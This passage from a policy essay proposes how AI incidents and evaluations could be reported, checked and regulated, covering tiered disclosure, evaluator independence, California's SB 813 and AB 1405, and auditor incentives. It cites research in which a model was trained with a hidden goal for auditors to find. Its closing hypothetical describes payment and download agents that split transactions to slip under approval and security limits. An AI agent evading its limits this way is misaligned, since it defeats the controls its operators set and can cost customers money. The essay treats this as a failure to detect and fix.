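*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 paper, argues that sharing risk information helps developers to improve their safety practices, emergency plans and screening of customers. That is a reason to include every developer. But a full account may contain a working attack or a trade secret, so different readers need different versions:

| Reader | What they would get | When |
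|---|---|---|
| Affected organisations | What the agent reached, and how to block it | At once |
| All developers and companies deploying agents | The failure, its conditions and how to search for it | Within days |
| Vetted developers and testers | Working attacks and detailed records, where they need them | After a security check |
| The public | What happened, how serious it was and who has fixed it | Once the most urgent repairs are complete |

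The public body should vet recipients on their ability to keep information safe, not on their size or trade association membership. Otherwise small developers could miss the most useful warnings. Public release can also reach people whom a vetted list would miss. Anyone can build on a freely downloadable model, so the public body will never have a complete list of the people who need a warning.

Competition law is another complication, which Wei and Heim list among the questions policymakers still have to settle. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four main American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had used an agreement to share pollution-control technology to delay installing it. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing. Sharing had given them a way to ensure that none got ahead, which resembles the worry about relying on a single safety method.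 If developers report separately to a public body that writes the warnings, they have fewer opportunities to make such a deal. Congress could also state that developers may share safety findings but may not agree not to compete on safety.

Outside evaluators also face limits on what they can publish. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each placed a researcher inside OpenAI for a review from 21 July to 11 August 2026. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to a Reuters story on CNA. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

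In June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol before it appeared. These terms were stricter than some earlier ones. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four developers including OpenAI, METR was able to tell readers that no undisclosed redaction had been important to its conclusions.

In November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, including Apollo Research, on terms that look better than earlier ones. According to thezvi's newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo says OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not merely unfavourable findings, and that it can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. However, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

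A public body could make such terms a minimum and also require a confidential copy of the full report. It could then warn other developers about a weakness without revealing where the evaluator found it. OpenAI might give evaluators less access because it would no longer control who read the results. That would be a loss, but at present the most detailed findings may help only the company under review.

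### Require a result, or a second kind of test

Regulators can set a goal and let each developer decide how to show that it has met the goal. For example, a rule could require that an agent be unable to reach any system outside an approved list. One developer might demonstrate this by trying to break out of the agent's environment, and another by having engineers inspect the network.

Britain's offshore oil industry works in roughly this way. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, the government started requiring operators to write a "safety case" explaining how they control the particular dangers of their installation. The approach suits industries in which every site is different, but writing a safety case can become mere paperwork. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. A review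 by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had been a box-ticking exercise and had missed the key dangers.

A goal also works only if someone can tell whether a developer has met it. An inspector can check a network connection, but nobody can directly observe that a model will never help make a weapon. For such dangers, regulators have to rely on tests, and they will be tempted to accept the most familiar one.

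A public body could require a second test that differs from the first in whatever is most likely to fail. NIST used this principle when it chose a backup encryption method based on different mathematics from its main one. In AI, the second test could use a different supplier, grader and kind of evidence. If one of Irregular's customers had also run another company's tests, it would at least have had some results that did not depend on Irregular's network settings.

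Competitors can provide a second test. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on the other's models and published the results. A competitor has a motive to look hard for faults, but also to exaggerate them. The models were already on sale, so the findings came too late to affect their release.

Requiring two tests costs more than requiring one and produces more false alarms, so regulators could limit the requirement to the most capable models and to agents with access to money, private data or important systems.

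### Rotate or license the testers

A developer could keep the same kinds of test but change who runs them, as financial regulation already requires for audits. The European Union makes banks and listed companies change their audit firm, normally after ten years, and the United States makes the lead audit partner step aside after five. A new tester may notice what the old one had stopped questioning. But it also has to learn how the developer's systems work and could miss problems its predecessor would have caught, so the two should work together on one model before the handover.

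Rotation would achieve little if every developer rotated among the same few suppliers. It also would not have helped with Irregular's faulty tests if all four developers had been using Irregular at the time. A public body would need to look across the industry and limit how many of the leading developers use the same tester at once.

Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* (2023) proposes a larger change. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which such a system would regulate. The government would decide what outcomes AI companies must achieve and license private regulators to make sure they do. Every company would have to buy the services of one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed to deliver the outcomes. This could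 produce new methods much faster than a government agency would, and it would let several operate at once.

California's SB 813 borrows some of this plan. An early version would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that legislators removed both provisions.

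The governor signed a much weaker law on 9 September 2026, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces. By 1 January 2028 the state's Government Operations Agency must set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, so the law does not impose a single test. They can charge the developers they assess, but not on terms that depend on the result. Nobody has to hire one, and designation does not mean the state endorses any model. In a lawsuit over harm, a court may consider that a developer had an audit but cannot treat it as conclusive.

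The last rule removes much of the danger of an official method, since developers can't use a passed audit as a defense, but it also removes much of the reason to pay for an audit. Other parts of the law could still encourage developers to converge on one method. The agency must align its criteria with existing standards where practicable and let developers reuse audits they had for other purposes. Reuse would save money but could mean that a model gets one audit instead of two.

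SB 813 does little to circulate findings. Each organisation must send the state a yearly summary of its methods, including any changes, but does not have to report its findings. The state could learn that five evaluators used five different methods without learning that one evaluator had found a serious flaw. Adding anonymised findings to the yearly summary would be a simple improvement.

A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors can perform audits that assess compliance with state law. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final version bars them only from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors who hope to join the company afterward therefore still have a reason to be lenient.

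### Will firms pick the lenient tester?

Developers will probably favor lenient evaluators if they can choose who evaluates them and a good result is worth money. Credit rating agencies are the best-known example. Companies that sell bonds usually pay an agency to rate them. In the early 1970s, Moody's charged the sellers, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found that Moody's gave the same bonds higher ratings than Standard & Poor's did. When Standard & Poor's began charging sellers in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

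Competition made credit ratings even less reliable. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Becker and Milbourn found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained customers, the two established agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting defaults. This finding counts against Hadfield and Clark's plan, which relies on competition to improve quality. They would answer that the government can withdraw licences, but it has to notice the leniency first. Officials noticed too late with mortgage securities. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were eventually downgraded.

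An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Factories there had to have their pollution audited, and each chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system. The researchers picked these factories' auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

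Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit on particles in smoke, but the researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met a pollution limit. The factories also polluted less, which is stronger evidence of success than the honest audits alone. Because the researchers changed several things together, it is hard to say how much each change contributed.

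SB 813's ban on payments that depend on results would not be enough to copy this success, because an evaluator on a fixed fee still has a reason to please a developer who might hire it again. Developers could instead pay into a fund, and a public body could assign the evaluators. Assignment could not be entirely random, because few organisations can test the most advanced models and some specialise. The public body could choose at random among those that are qualified and have no conflict of interest.

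Checking an AI evaluator is also harder than measuring smoke again, since two honest evaluators may disagree. One solution is to give evaluators a model with a known flaw and see who finds it. Marks and colleagues (2025) tried something similar at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, training a model to have a hidden goal and asking four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded. The fourth had no access to the model's weights or training data, so a public body would need to give every evaluator the same access before comparing them. A planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one, but missing several would still be grounds for withdrawing an evaluator's licence.

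### One report, from start to finish

Imagine that a small company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent needs approval for any payment above £5,000. It tries to pay an £8,000 invoice and the payment system refuses, so it splits the invoice into two payments of £4,000. The bank blocks the second one. The invoice is genuine and no money is lost, but the agent has got round its limit.

An engineer notices the near miss the next morning and reports it to the separate body. She lets the body tell the model's developer, but not the regulator. An analyst phones her to ask about the agent's instructions, which were to clear every invoice by the end of the day. The company keeps the logs. Nobody can use her report against her or the company, but the logs and bank records have no special protection.

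Two days later the public body warns all developers and companies that deploy payment agents. The warning includes the model version and a description of the refused payment, the instruction to finish by evening, and the two smaller payments, but no test. The body tells readers to search for several payments to one supplier that add up to an amount the system had just refused. It adds that the instruction may have caused the behavior, but that nobody has confirmed this.

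A second developer searches its records and finds 14 similar cases with a different model. In one, the invoice was fraudulent and a customer lost £6,000. That case counts as serious harm under the mandatory rules, so the developer has to tell the regulator and the customer. The customer can sue, using the logs as evidence. A third developer finds no split payments, but one of its engineers checks whether its agent gets round other limits in the same way and finds that it splits large downloads to stay under a security threshold. The public body adds this to its warning. An official payment test would have had no reason to cover downloads.

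The public body then assigns two evaluators from its pool. One tests agents in a simulated company where payments are refused. The other tests the payment system instead of the model, checking whether the system adds up related payments before applying the limit. The first developer's newest model passes the simulation every time, but the payment system fails its check, so a different model or a hacker could still get round the limit.

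A month after the first report, the public body corrects its explanation because clearer instructions made the behaviour rarer but did not stop it. It now recommends that payment systems enforce a total limit for each supplier. The regulator adopts the goal that an agent must not exceed its spending limit by splitting a payment, and lets companies decide how to meet it. After six months, the public body publishes the replies. Nine developers have fixed the problem, two say it does not affect them, and one has not answered. The evaluators first visit the two that say they are unaffected.
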